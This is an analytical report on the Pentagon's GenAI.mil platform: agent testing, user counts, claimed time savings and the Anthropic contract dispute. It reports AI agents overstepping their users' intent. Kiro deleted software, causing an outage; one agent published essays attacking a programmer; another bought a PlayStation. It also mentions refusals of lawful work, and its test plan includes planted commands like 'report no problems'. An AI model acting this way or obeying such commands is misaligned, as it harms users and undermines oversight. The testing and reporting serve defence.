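Suppose a contract specialist wants an agent to check statements of work before they reach a contracting officer. She starts by limiting the agent to listing possible problems. It won't rewrite the statement or approve it, because approval is the contracting officer's decision.

Next she makes a checklist from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main federal rulebook for purchases, along with its defense supplement and her office's template. A dozen rules are enough for a first version. They might include these:

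- The statement describes results that someone can measure.
- Government staff don't supervise the contractor's employees as if they were their own, which the rules generally forbid.
- The contractor doesn't make decisions reserved for officials, such as awarding contracts.
- The statement doesn't demand a particular brand without a written justification.

She uploads the text of those rules, with the date of each, and leaves out the rest of the regulation. She instructs the agent to mark each rule "met", "not met" or "can't tell", quote the sentence it relied on and cite the rule. She also tells it to report any command hidden in the statement instead of following it, although such an instruction isn't a reliable defense.

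She tries the agent on a draft contract for cleaning a dining hall. The draft includes the line "the contractor shall keep the floors clean", which gives an inspector nothing to measure. A better version would require floors free of visible dirt at a daily inspection, with no more than two failures a month. The draft also puts the cleaners under the mess sergeant's daily orders, which breaks the rule on supervision. The agent should catch both problems. If the inspection plan is in an attachment she hasn't uploaded, the agent should answer "can't tell".

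One good result isn't enough to release the agent. Google Cloud advises testing at every stage but doesn't say how many cases to use. A common statistical rule offers a starting point. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* cases, its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That limit is about 10% after 30 cases without a mistake, 5% after 60, and 1% after 300. The rule works only if the cases are independent and resemble future work, so testing 60 versions of one cleaning contract would prove little.

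Sixty flawed statements would be reasonable for an agent that assists a human reviewer. An agent that replaced the reviewer would need hundreds. The specialist also needs some sound statements and a few awkward ones:

| Test documents | Number | What should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Old statements, each with a known serious problem | 60 | The agent misses any of the problems |
| Old statements that experienced reviewers consider sound | 20 | It reports serious problems in more than three |
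| Statements with missing pages or attachments | 5 | It marks a rule "met" without evidence |
| Statements that rely on a rule since replaced | 5 | It accepts the old rule |
| Statements with a planted command, such as "report no problems" | 5 | It obeys the command |

An invented rule or a false quotation in any of these tests should stop the release, but clumsy wording or a badly formatted table shouldn't. Because Gemini's answers vary, she should run each document three times. That makes 285 runs, which would take about three working days at five minutes each.

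She also needs to use other documents when writing the instructions and save these 95 for the test. If the agent misses a problem and she changes the instructions, running the same document again can show only that she has fixed that one case, so she needs to test the change on new examples of the problem.

The agent's one miss in 60 could matter even though human reviewers miss things too. A reviewer who sees a clean report is likely to read the statement faster, so a problem the agent missed may get less attention than it would have without the agent. The office could test this by giving the same statements to two groups of reviewers, one with the agent's reports and one without.

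If the agent passes, a few colleagues can use it for a month and record which of its warnings they accepted and which problems they found themselves. The second list matters more because the agent's reports can't show what it missed.

### How agents go wrong

An agent can keep applying outdated rules. The government began rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation in 2025, so a checklist that was correct in the spring could be wrong by autumn. In an ordinary chat, the user picks the file and may notice its date, but people who use a colleague's agent may never see which edition it contains. The specialist can have the agent print the date of its rules at the top of every report, and she can set a date by which she must check the rules or withdraw the agent. She should also repeat the tests whenever the Pentagon changes the underlying model.

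Copying instructions can spread a mistake quickly. If the brigade at Fort Hood left a rule out of its instructions and ten offices copied them, all ten would still be missing the rule after the brigade corrected its own version. An office that borrows instructions should record where they came from and test them on its own contracts.

Agents can also do more than their users meant. Breaking Defense describes an Amazon agent named Kiro that reportedly upgraded software by deleting it and starting again, which caused a 13-hour outage. Another published essays accusing a programmer of prejudice after the programmer rejected its code changes. A third, which ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes".

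None of these incidents happened on GenAI.mil, where an agent without outside connections can't delete a service or buy anything. It can still exceed its instructions when it edits a document. An agent asked to correct the grammar in a statement of work might also change "may" to "shall", which turns an option into a duty. The consequences would be more serious if DISA approved connections to email, because an agent could then send the draft to a company before the competition opened. Builders should give agents read-only access wherever possible, and a person should approve anything an agent sends, deletes or buys.

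### Letting everyone build or publishing approved agents

The best reason to let everyone build agents is that a clerk who fills in a form every week knows it better than a central office does. Malpass told an intelligence conference that "anybody across the Department" could now adapt AI to their own work. Most of these agents carry little risk. If an agent that drafts meeting agendas works badly, its owner will stop using it.

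A central office can test an agent properly, keep its rules current and spare 50 units from building the same thing. The CDAO had begun releasing its own agents by late April, according to DefenseScoop. But a central office works more slowly than the units themselves, and its agents may not fit a unit's template.

The CDAO couldn't realistically review every agent. Spending an hour on each of 100,000 agents would take about 50 people a full year. Giving only the 1,000 most widely used agents the three-day test would take about 12 people a full year, and a department of three million can spare them. Andrew Mapes, another senior CDAO official, told the same conference that the Pentagon was in a "race" and couldn't take five to ten years to introduce something new. Three days of testing wouldn't cause that kind of delay.

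A sensible compromise would let people build agents freely for themselves and their immediate teams, but require a review before an agent is shared more widely, covering its named owner, test results and expiry date. Google Cloud says that in the commercial product, an owner can share an agent with up to 1,500 individual accounts, but only an administrator can share it with a whole group. The Pentagon could require the review before an administrator does so, but by then up to 1,500 people could have access, which is far too many for an untested agent that checks safety or legal rules. Such agents should need a review even if only ten people use them.

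Executive Gov described a Marine Corps approval rule for separate AI tools, issued seven weeks before Agent Designer arrived. The Marine Corps doesn't appear to have said whether the rule applies to agents on GenAI.mil.

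## Measuring use and time saved

Pentagon officials have announced a new count of GenAI.mil users about once a month since the launch, often in a speech. The counts don't all measure the same thing. A unique user is someone who has logged in at least once, so an officer who tried the site in December 2025 and never went back is still in the total. A daily user is someone who uses the site on a given day, so the daily count can fall if people stop using it.

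The most detailed figures come from a LinkedIn post by Michael's office, which CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) summarized on 22 May. A week earlier, the head of the CDAO had given a House subcommittee a slightly lower number of users (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley 2026) reported the count for early July. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper 2026) and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham 2026) each gave another count in the same week of September.

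| Date in 2026 | Number | What it counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 1.1 million | Unique users | DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | More than 1.2 million | "Discrete users" | DefenseScoop |
| 1 May | 1.3 million | Personnel using the site | SOAA |
| 14 May | Over 1.2 million | Users | Stanley |
| 22 May | 1.3 million, and more than 57 million prompts | Users, and requests typed since launch | CDO Magazine |
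| 12 June | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" | DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | Over 1.6 million | People who had ever used the site | CDAO |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Users | Kelley |
| 13 August | 1.7 million | "Active users" | CNAS |
| 22 September | 1.7 million, and about 500,000 | People who had ever used the site, and people using it "pretty much every day" | Harper |
| 24 September | More than 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

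Some of these numbers were probably out of date when officials gave them. Stanley gave Congress a figure of 1.2 million two weeks after his department had announced 1.3 million in a press release. The share of the workforce is also uncertain, because officials give different figures for its size. A total of 1.7 million is 57% of the three million people Michael cited at the launch, and 49% of the three and a half million he cited in June. Marcuse's CNAS article called it "more than 42 percent" of the defense population, which implies about four million people.

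The last two rows contradict each other, since a site can't have more users in one week than it has had in total. Mazol's 1.7 million may have been out of date. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the same figure on 1 September, and it had barely changed since early July. ChatGPT and Grok joined the site on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*) and may have attracted people who hadn't used Gemini. The system may also count users of each product separately, so that someone who tried all three would be counted three times. The Pentagon isn't known to have explained the difference or published a newer count. Until it does, 2 million is an unreliable figure for the site's total users.

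### Did 1.5 million people use it every day?

In June, Michael told a Hudson Institute audience that one and a half million people were "using AI every day". DefenseScoop's headline was more cautious, stating only that 1.5 million people used the site, but other outlets repeated the daily claim. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) referred to "1.5 million daily users".

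Eleven days after Michael spoke, the CDAO said just over 1.6 million people had ever used the site. If both figures were right, about 94% of the people who had ever logged in were using it every day. The other 6% would have to include everyone who was on leave, at sea or in the field, as well as everyone who had tried the site and not liked it. Consumer apps that people open for fun rarely keep such a large share of the people who try them.

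The number of prompts is a better measure of use, because people have to type something to use a chatbot. GenAI.mil launched 164 days before 22 May.

57,000,000 prompts ÷ 1,300,000 users ≈ 44 prompts each

164 days ÷ 44 prompts ≈ one prompt every four days

Some of those people joined late, but most didn't, since the site already had 1.1 million users by 2 February. Even counting only the period's 115 or so working days, the average was one prompt every two and a half working days. People who use a chatbot seriously usually send several prompts in one sitting, asking for a draft and then for changes, so the average person probably visited much less often than that.

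The 57 million prompts average about 500,000 per working day over 115 working days. Even if each person sent only one prompt a day, no more than half a million people could have used the site on an average working day. At five prompts each, the number would be about 100,000.

Some of the figures in the LinkedIn post may have been a month or more old, because it gave 870,000 agent sessions, fewer than the 1.1 million that an official had already reported in mid-April. But even if people had sent all 57 million prompts by mid-April, the average would have been only about 650,000 per working day.

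Michael was speaking three weeks after the post, and use could have grown by then, but the September estimate from Mazol, his deputy, makes it very unlikely that it had tripled. Mazol told a conference that of the 1.7 million, "I would say we've got about half a million power users", meaning people who seemed to use the tools nearly every day. That is a third of Michael's figure, even though it came three months later and after two more products had been added to the site. Michael had most likely taken a count of everyone who had ever logged in and described them as using the site "every day".

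Half a million daily users would still be an impressive result, about one in six people in a department where many don't work at a desk. Jacob Glassman, the official in Michael's office who reported the April count, told DefenseScoop that he never expected everyone to use the site because "we have a lot of mechanics".

But Mazol's estimate also needs support. Half a million people sending five prompts a day would send 2.5 million, five times the daily average up to May. Document uploads suggest slower growth. Users had uploaded 6.9 million documents by 22 May, according to CDO Magazine, or about 42,000 a day. Marcuse put the total at more than 11 million in August, or about 49,000 a day since May. Daily uploads rose by about a sixth while the number of users rose by almost a third. These figures only weakly suggest that newer users used the site less, because people can use it every day without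 uploading anything and the two totals may not count documents in the same way.

The Pentagon could show how much people use GenAI.mil by publishing how many used it on at least ten working days in the past month, along with the median number of prompts they sent. A median would show what a typical user does, whereas a few heavy users can raise an average. The site's logs should already contain the data the CDAO would need to calculate both figures.

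Every answer takes computing power, so more prompts mean higher costs. Stanley told the September conference that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". According to Harper, Stanley wanted the department to choose models of the right size for each job to limit running costs. An employee who asks a large model to fix a comma increases both the prompt count and the cost but saves almost no time.

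### From 80,000 users, or from 700,000

Michael also said in June that the department had only 80,000 AI users in December 2025. Going from 80,000 to 1.5 million is an increase of 1,775%, the same figure the department used in a headline in May. Constantin treated the 80,000 as the number of GenAI.mil users at launch, which made the site appear to have grown nineteenfold in six months.

Mazol gave a different date for the same number. He said in September that roughly 80,000 people were using generative AI when the second Trump administration "came in" (January 2025), and that they used "homebrew" models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. Neither man explained whether the 80,000 included everyone who had ever used such a tool or only regular users.

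The December 2025 figure is far too low if it counts everyone who had ever used AI at work. The laboratory's NIPRGPT alone had reached 700,000 people by the time it closed at the end of that month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Measured from that starting point, the growth is much smaller.

| Starting figure | Later figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 AI users (Michael and Mazol) | 1.5 million, June 2026 | About 19 times |
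| 80,000 AI users | 500,000 near-daily users, September 2026 | About 6 times |
| 700,000 people who had ever used NIPRGPT | 1.5 million, June 2026 | About 2.1 times |
| 700,000 people who had ever used NIPRGPT | 1.7 million who had ever used GenAI.mil, September 2026 | About 2.4 times |

The last row is the fairest comparison because both of its numbers count everyone who ever logged in. Adding the Army's 75,000 CamoGPT users and 19,000 early Workspace sign-ups would lower the multiple a little more, though some of those people had surely used NIPRGPT too.

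GenAI.mil reached 1.1 million people in 55 days, while the older tool, NIPRGPT, took about 18 months to reach 700,000. GenAI.mil's advantages included an order from the secretary of defense and the closure of its main competitor. After the first 55 days, growth slowed to about 100,000 new users over the next 80 days, then picked up again in May and June.

Regular use of AI in the department may have grown far more than twofold if most of NIPRGPT's 700,000 users tried it once and left. Checking this would require NIPRGPT's daily user count, which does not appear to have been published.

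### The report that took five hours

Michael's best-known example of time saved is an annual report to Congress that would have taken 200 staff hours and now takes five. He told it in the voice of an imaginary employee who loads "all the papers" into the site and asks for a draft. He didn't name the report, the office or the year.

It isn't clear which work the 200 hours and the five hours each covered. Michael said "200 hours of staffing time", and in a military headquarters, "staffing" a document often means sending it to other offices for comments and approval. If the 200 hours included those steps and the five hours covered only the draft, he was comparing a whole process with one part of it.

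Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a 200-hour report takes 60 hours of gathering material, 50 of writing, 30 of checking and 60 of getting approval. Gemini cuts the writing to five hours, but checking rises to 45 hours because the staff no longer know where each sentence came from. The report now takes 170 hours. An official could truthfully say that Gemini cut writing time by 90%, although the office saved only 15% of the total time.

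Gathering the material might also get quicker. An annual report often repeats much of last year's, and a model can update a standard description from new files in seconds. These reports are therefore one of the more promising uses of the site, and a large time saving is plausible. But the model can also copy last year's mistakes into the new report in different wording.

Glassman had told a similar story in April, in more detail. A team in his directorate owed Congress a report but had lost people. "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can," he told them, and about a week later they said it was the best report they had written in five years. He didn't name the report either, according to DefenseScoop. It may be the one Michael had in mind, since both men work in the same part of the Pentagon, but neither has said so. If it is, the week the team took is a more useful figure than the five hours,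 because it probably included reading the draft.

The people who wrote the report also judged its quality, and they were telling their boss that his suggestion had worked. They may have been right, but a committee staffer who had read all five years' reports would be a better judge, especially if the staffer had checked some of the figures against their sources.

Glassman also mentioned that the department had lost staff through the Deferred Resignation Program, which offered federal employees months of paid leave if they agreed to quit. He said those who remained were "pressurized" to use the new tools, at a time when the war with Iran was adding to their work. The staff losses are a reason for caution about any before-and-after comparison, because a team with half its people will spend fewer hours on a report whether or not it has a chatbot. Some of that reduction may come from less checking.

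Even if Michael's figure is right, reports to Congress are a small part of the department's work. It sends Congress more than 1,400 a year, according to Hale. Saving 195 hours on every one would free 273,000 hours, the work of about 150 people in a department of three million. If half a million daily users each saved ten minutes a day on emails and forms, they would save more than that in four days. Small savings, which nobody describes at conferences, would therefore matter much more than the dramatic ones.

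The CDAO also wrote in June that people were "cutting many tasks from months to days", and Marcuse wrote that work which had taken days or weeks now took minutes. These are probably calendar times, not hours of work. In written testimony to Congress, Stanley said that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting "from days into seconds", but he made no such comparison for GenAI.mil. He listed its users, training and agents, and wrote that the agents reduce costs and help staff meet legislative requirements "in record time".

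### Whether anyone could measure the gain

Glassman doubted that there would ever be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains. He compared the problem to measuring how much time PCs and Microsoft Word had saved over typewriters. He also told DefenseScoop that he wasn't very concerned with the number of users and was more interested in the efficiencies.

He is right that no one will produce a single reliable total. Ten minutes saved on an email doesn't show up in a budget, and the person who saved it may spend it improving the email or taking a longer break. But the Pentagon can time particular jobs, just as an office with typewriters could easily have timed how long it took to correct a page on each machine. Very large gains are the easiest to detect.

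A common rule of thumb gives the number of jobs that a trial needs in each of its two groups:

jobs per group ≈ 16 × (spread ÷ difference)²

The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how much the time varies from job to job. The difference is the smallest saving the trial should be able to detect. Suppose the spread is half the average time. Detecting a saving of 20% would then take about 100 jobs in each group, and detecting a saving of 50% would take 16. For a fall from 200 hours to five, the formula gives about four. Ten reports in each group would be more sensible, since the formula is unreliable for very small numbers, and the department could still run that trial in one reporting season.

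Everyone already has access to the site, so the trial would have to randomly assign tasks instead of people. For example, an office that prepares award packages could draw lots to decide whether staff write each new one with GenAI.mil or without any AI, with half assigned to each method. Staff would use the site as usual for all other work. Drawing lots would prevent them from using Gemini for the easy packages and writing the difficult ones themselves.

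The hours should include everyone's work from the day the job arrives until someone signs the document, including supervisors' corrections, plus any later repairs, such as fixing a wrong date after a board returns the package. Two experienced reviewers would grade each package without knowing how it was written and check its facts against the service member's records. If the AI packages took 20% less time but contained twice as many false statements, the office could decide whether the time saved justified the extra errors.

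The trial should also record the length of every document, because longer documents take more time to read. A model can turn half a page of notes into three fluent pages, which saves the writer an hour but takes each of ten readers five more minutes.

Staff might get faster with practice, so results from the first month could understate the benefit. The models also change. Marcuse wrote that Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the department on 19 May 2026, the same day it reached the public. A trial that ran through such a change would have to record which model produced each document. Timing 200 award packages is a small job compared with giving an AI system to three million people.

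The department could also have used the waiting list for training to run a second trial at almost no cost. It could have filled the places by lottery and, two months later, given the winners and those still waiting the same short task, comparing the time they took and the mistakes they missed. This would have measured the value of the training, not of the site, but it would have helped the department decide how many more places to pay for.

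Michael said the department already does "case studies" of how people use the site and shares the results. These could help staff find good ideas, but they can't show the average gain, because offices that tried Gemini and stopped using it are unlikely to volunteer for a case study.

### What auditors and Congress have asked for

On 29 June 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, announced a follow-up evaluation to find out what has happened to AI recommendations that remain open from five earlier reports. *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (DoW Office of Inspector General, 2026) was sent to Michael's office, among others, but doesn't mention GenAI.mil.

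Two of the five reports are about quantum technologies. Another two are classified. One covers the intelligence agencies' use of language software, and the other covers how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery and maps, has worked to adopt Maven. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) comes closest to GenAI.mil because it examined how the CDAO governs and buys AI. It found that the CDAO was overdue on some of its work, and it came out a year before GenAI.mil opened.

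The follow-up may therefore show whether the office that runs GenAI.mil has fixed older problems with its management. It won't show how many people use the site or how much time they save unless the inspector general widens it. That is possible, since the announcement says the objective may change and invites suggestions from management. The eventual report may use the CDAO's new name, as the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026).

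Congress had already put some AI requirements into the defense act for fiscal 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists one that adds AI to the department's cybersecurity training and another that sets deadlines for the officials who approve cloud services. The training might prevent some leaks and the deadlines might bring new features to staff sooner, but neither would measure whether those features save time.

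Several proposals for the next year's act addressed the question more directly. In early June 2026, members of a House Armed Services Committee subcommittee offered a package of amendments. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed that the CDAO report to Congress on how it gathers employees' opinions while an AI system is being introduced and afterward. The report would describe the methods and might not include the opinions, but a proper survey would reach far more people than the handful who spoke to reporters in December.

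Sara Jacobs, also a California Democrat, wanted the department's system for reporting AI incidents to include "inappropriate reliance on AI outputs". If an officer signed a worksheet without noticing that Gemini had left out a hazard, that would then count as an incident, even if the software had worked normally. Such reports would give the department its first figures on harm to compare with the hours saved. The true number would be higher, because the reports would depend on people admitting that they hadn't checked. Another of her amendments called for common definitions of the AI systems on the department's shared platforms, which might settle what counts as an agent.

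On 18 June, six days after Michael described the five-hour report, Jacobs drafted an amendment that would require defense officials to disclose, with every report or briefing to Congress, whether and how they had used generative AI to prepare it (Jacobs, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The Army already asked its staff to label documents prepared with generative AI.

The amendment wouldn't require officials to record how long a report took or list the mistakes they had corrected. They could satisfy it with the same vague sentence every time, such as "generative AI assisted with drafting". But congressional staff would know which reports to check against their sources, and they could compare each one with the previous year's edition, which people had written without AI.

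## Adding ChatGPT and Grok, and leaving out Claude

For almost nine months, every GenAI.mil user the Pentagon counted was using Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok opened to users on 31 August 2026. Claude was never added, although officials told DefenseScoop in December 2025 that a panel on the site suggested all three were coming soon.

### Promised in winter, opened in summer

On 22 December 2025, two weeks after GenAI.mil opened, the Pentagon announced an agreement to add Grok, with a target of "early 2026" (Department of War, *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*). In January, Hegseth said Grok "will go live later this month" (Air University, *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). On 9 February, the department announced a partnership with OpenAI to add ChatGPT (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*).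 OpenAI said the same day that it "will deploy" a custom version (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026).

Some news sites mistook these plans for launches. HODL FM's story on the February announcement described Grok as already available on the platform. OpenAI had made the mistake easier by writing that it was "joining the other frontier AI labs on GenAI.mil", although Google was the only lab there.

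The work of preparing a model for GenAI.mil partly explains ChatGPT's delay. Work on a version for CUI began in February, according to Tucker, and in mid-June OpenAI expected it to open in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). A former defense official who had taken part in such tests told Tucker that the preparation is "arduous". Engineers have to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, assemble the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask. While DISA builds this environment, the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could break into it or the model could escape from it.

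That explains why the work took months, but not why it missed the July date. The Pentagon has given no public reason for Grok's eight-month wait.

Claude might have been ready before ChatGPT or Grok. It received authorization for Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic would still have had to prepare a version for GenAI.mil, but it already had the kind of security approval that Google had used to join the platform first.

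### What the two products add

ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, opened with chat, file uploads, projects and custom GPTs, and the Department of War promised more features later. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could use it for repetitive tasks such as filling out travel forms. A defense official who spoke to Tucker liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for "text-based work". That is one person's preference, and the Pentagon hasn't published a comparison of the two on the same tasks.

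Grok for Government lets users choose between fast and expert modes or leave the choice to the software. According to the Department of War, it also has customizable workspaces, projects that persist between sessions, and reusable "playbooks". The department suggested that buyers use it for market research and logisticians for supply chain work. In December the department had also promised "real-time global insights" from X, Musk's social network, but the August announcement didn't mention them. Leaving them out may be for the best, since staff had already complained about Gemini drawing on ordinary web pages, and posts on X are harder to verify.

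Projects may be the most useful addition. Early testers of GenAI.mil disliked uploading the same files repeatedly, and they wouldn't have to if a project kept those files.

Lopez wrote that users could now get "a first, second and third opinion". As with the cross-checking in Ask Sage, comparing the three is mainly useful when they disagree, since agreement doesn't prove much. If Gemini gives a safety distance in meters and ChatGPT gives the same number in feet, the user knows to check the regulation.

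### The January strategy

On 9 January 2026, a month after the launch, Hegseth signed an AI strategy that named GenAI.mil as one of seven "pace-setting projects" (Department of War, 2026). The project was meant to give three million people access to leading American models "at all classification levels". At the time, the site had one supplier and ran on one unclassified network, so it was only a first stage. Each project was to have a single leader and demonstrate its progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Michael.

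Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told the CDAO to get suppliers' latest models to staff within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing models in future. Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived eight weeks after commercial customers got it, but Gemini 3.5 Flash arrived on the day of its release, according to a Google employee. ChatGPT took 203 days from its announcement, though the 30-day target suits new versions of a product already on the site better than a supplier's first product.

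Frequent updates also require frequent retesting of agents, and an office using models from three suppliers could be retesting all year. Hegseth accepted this kind of risk in general terms, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that models don't reliably do what people intend. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The argument for speed is stronger for cyber defense, where attackers may have the newest model, than for GenAI.mil, where an older model can still draft a decent memo.

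The strategy's instructions on contracts had the largest consequences. AI companies normally publish a usage policy, a list of things customers may not do with their products. Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. Under such a clause, the supplier can't add its own limits to those in the law, and the Pentagon's lawyers would usually be the first to decide what the law allows.

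### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's department was already arguing with Anthropic about such a clause. The dispute had begun in the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, when the Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding on each target.

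Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Michael from December to early March. On weapons, he argued that Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency may lawfully hold millions of separate records about people's travel and purchases, too many for staff to read, but a model could combine them into a profile of every person. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided against Anthropic.

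A defender of the Pentagon can reply that if the law on surveillance is out of date, Congress should change it, not a software company. Michael made a more practical objection in a court declaration. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to call a supplier during a missile attack, and this is probably the government's best argument for refusing Anthropic's terms.

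Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet defense needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was essential.

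Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation on X and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to the military.

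He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had signed a memo describing Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat".

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. A federal district court in California heard the challenge involving the older law, which covers sensitive national security systems. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the challenge involving a 2018 law on supply chain security.

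In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change a model after delivering it or switch it off. Michael had first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the end, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model but argued that it couldn't trust the company.

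Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and had denied it a fair hearing. They had also broken the department's rules, under which the under secretary for intelligence assesses such risks. Michael had written the four-page assessment himself while he was negotiating with the company. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

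The Washington court ruled the other way on 25 September by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk under the 2018 law. He noted that restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

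The second ruling still bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, despite Anthropic's victory in August. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed decisions favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

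The judges applied different laws, but they also disagreed about why Hegseth had acted. His post on X complained about the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", which supports Lin's view that he was punishing speech. It also accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, which supports Katsas's view that the dispute was about a contract.

At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined Katsas's opinion, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are also black boxes, and the Pentagon offers them to its entire workforce. Unpredictability alone can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Claude, so the government's case depends on whether it had good reason to distrust Anthropic.

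The Pentagon could also have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, as the legal blog Notice & Comment pointed out. That would have been simpler and kept Claude off GenAI.mil just as effectively. The Pentagon argued that it should decide how to use the software it buys, but that is a clearer reason to reject Anthropic's contract than to label the company a security risk.

The two disputed limits would have made little difference to people on GenAI.mil. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Tucker they didn't want to use the site's models for combat. The surveillance limit might have mattered occasionally, since a lot of data about Americans is unclassified.

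### What the other suppliers accepted

The wording of Google's contract for GenAI.mil isn't public, but Google probably accepted a lawful-use clause. The Pentagon demanded one from Anthropic as a condition of joining the same site, at about the time Google was preparing to launch there. Hegseth also said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The clearest evidence is Google's April 2026 extension to classified networks, which gave Google no veto over lawful operational decisions, though it covers different work.

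OpenAI said more about its position. In February it wrote that the safeguards in its GenAI.mil models were compatible with "all lawful uses". Joe Larson, who leads its government sales, later promised "clear safeguards, meaningful human judgment, and accountability for high-stakes decisions". He didn't say that OpenAI could enforce these principles by refusing a use.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic lost its own. In a later memo to his staff, which leaked to the press, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on "safety theater". As the head of a competitor, he had an obvious interest in criticizing the deal.

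A lawful-use clause also doesn't guarantee that a model will do what a user asks. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from its staff, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The staff's work was legal, but the company had trained that version for the general public. A soldier writing a training plan on chemical weapons defense could get a similar refusal from any of the products on GenAI.mil, whatever its contract permits. Staff who get these refusals need someone to report them to and a supplier willing to adjust the model.

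### Models for the classified networks

The Pentagon also negotiated to put commercial models on its secret and top secret networks. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that in January the Pentagon planned to use Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. Google signed its extension in April. In September Michael's deputy still described putting frontier models on those networks as a future step, so the agreements hadn't yet given most staff access.

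Anthropic had been ahead of the others on sensitive work. It held a top secret facility clearance, and defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the agencies used special national security versions of Claude through other companies' platforms. On 5 March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems. Even so, Lin cited news reports from April that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

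### Whether three suppliers prevent dependence on one

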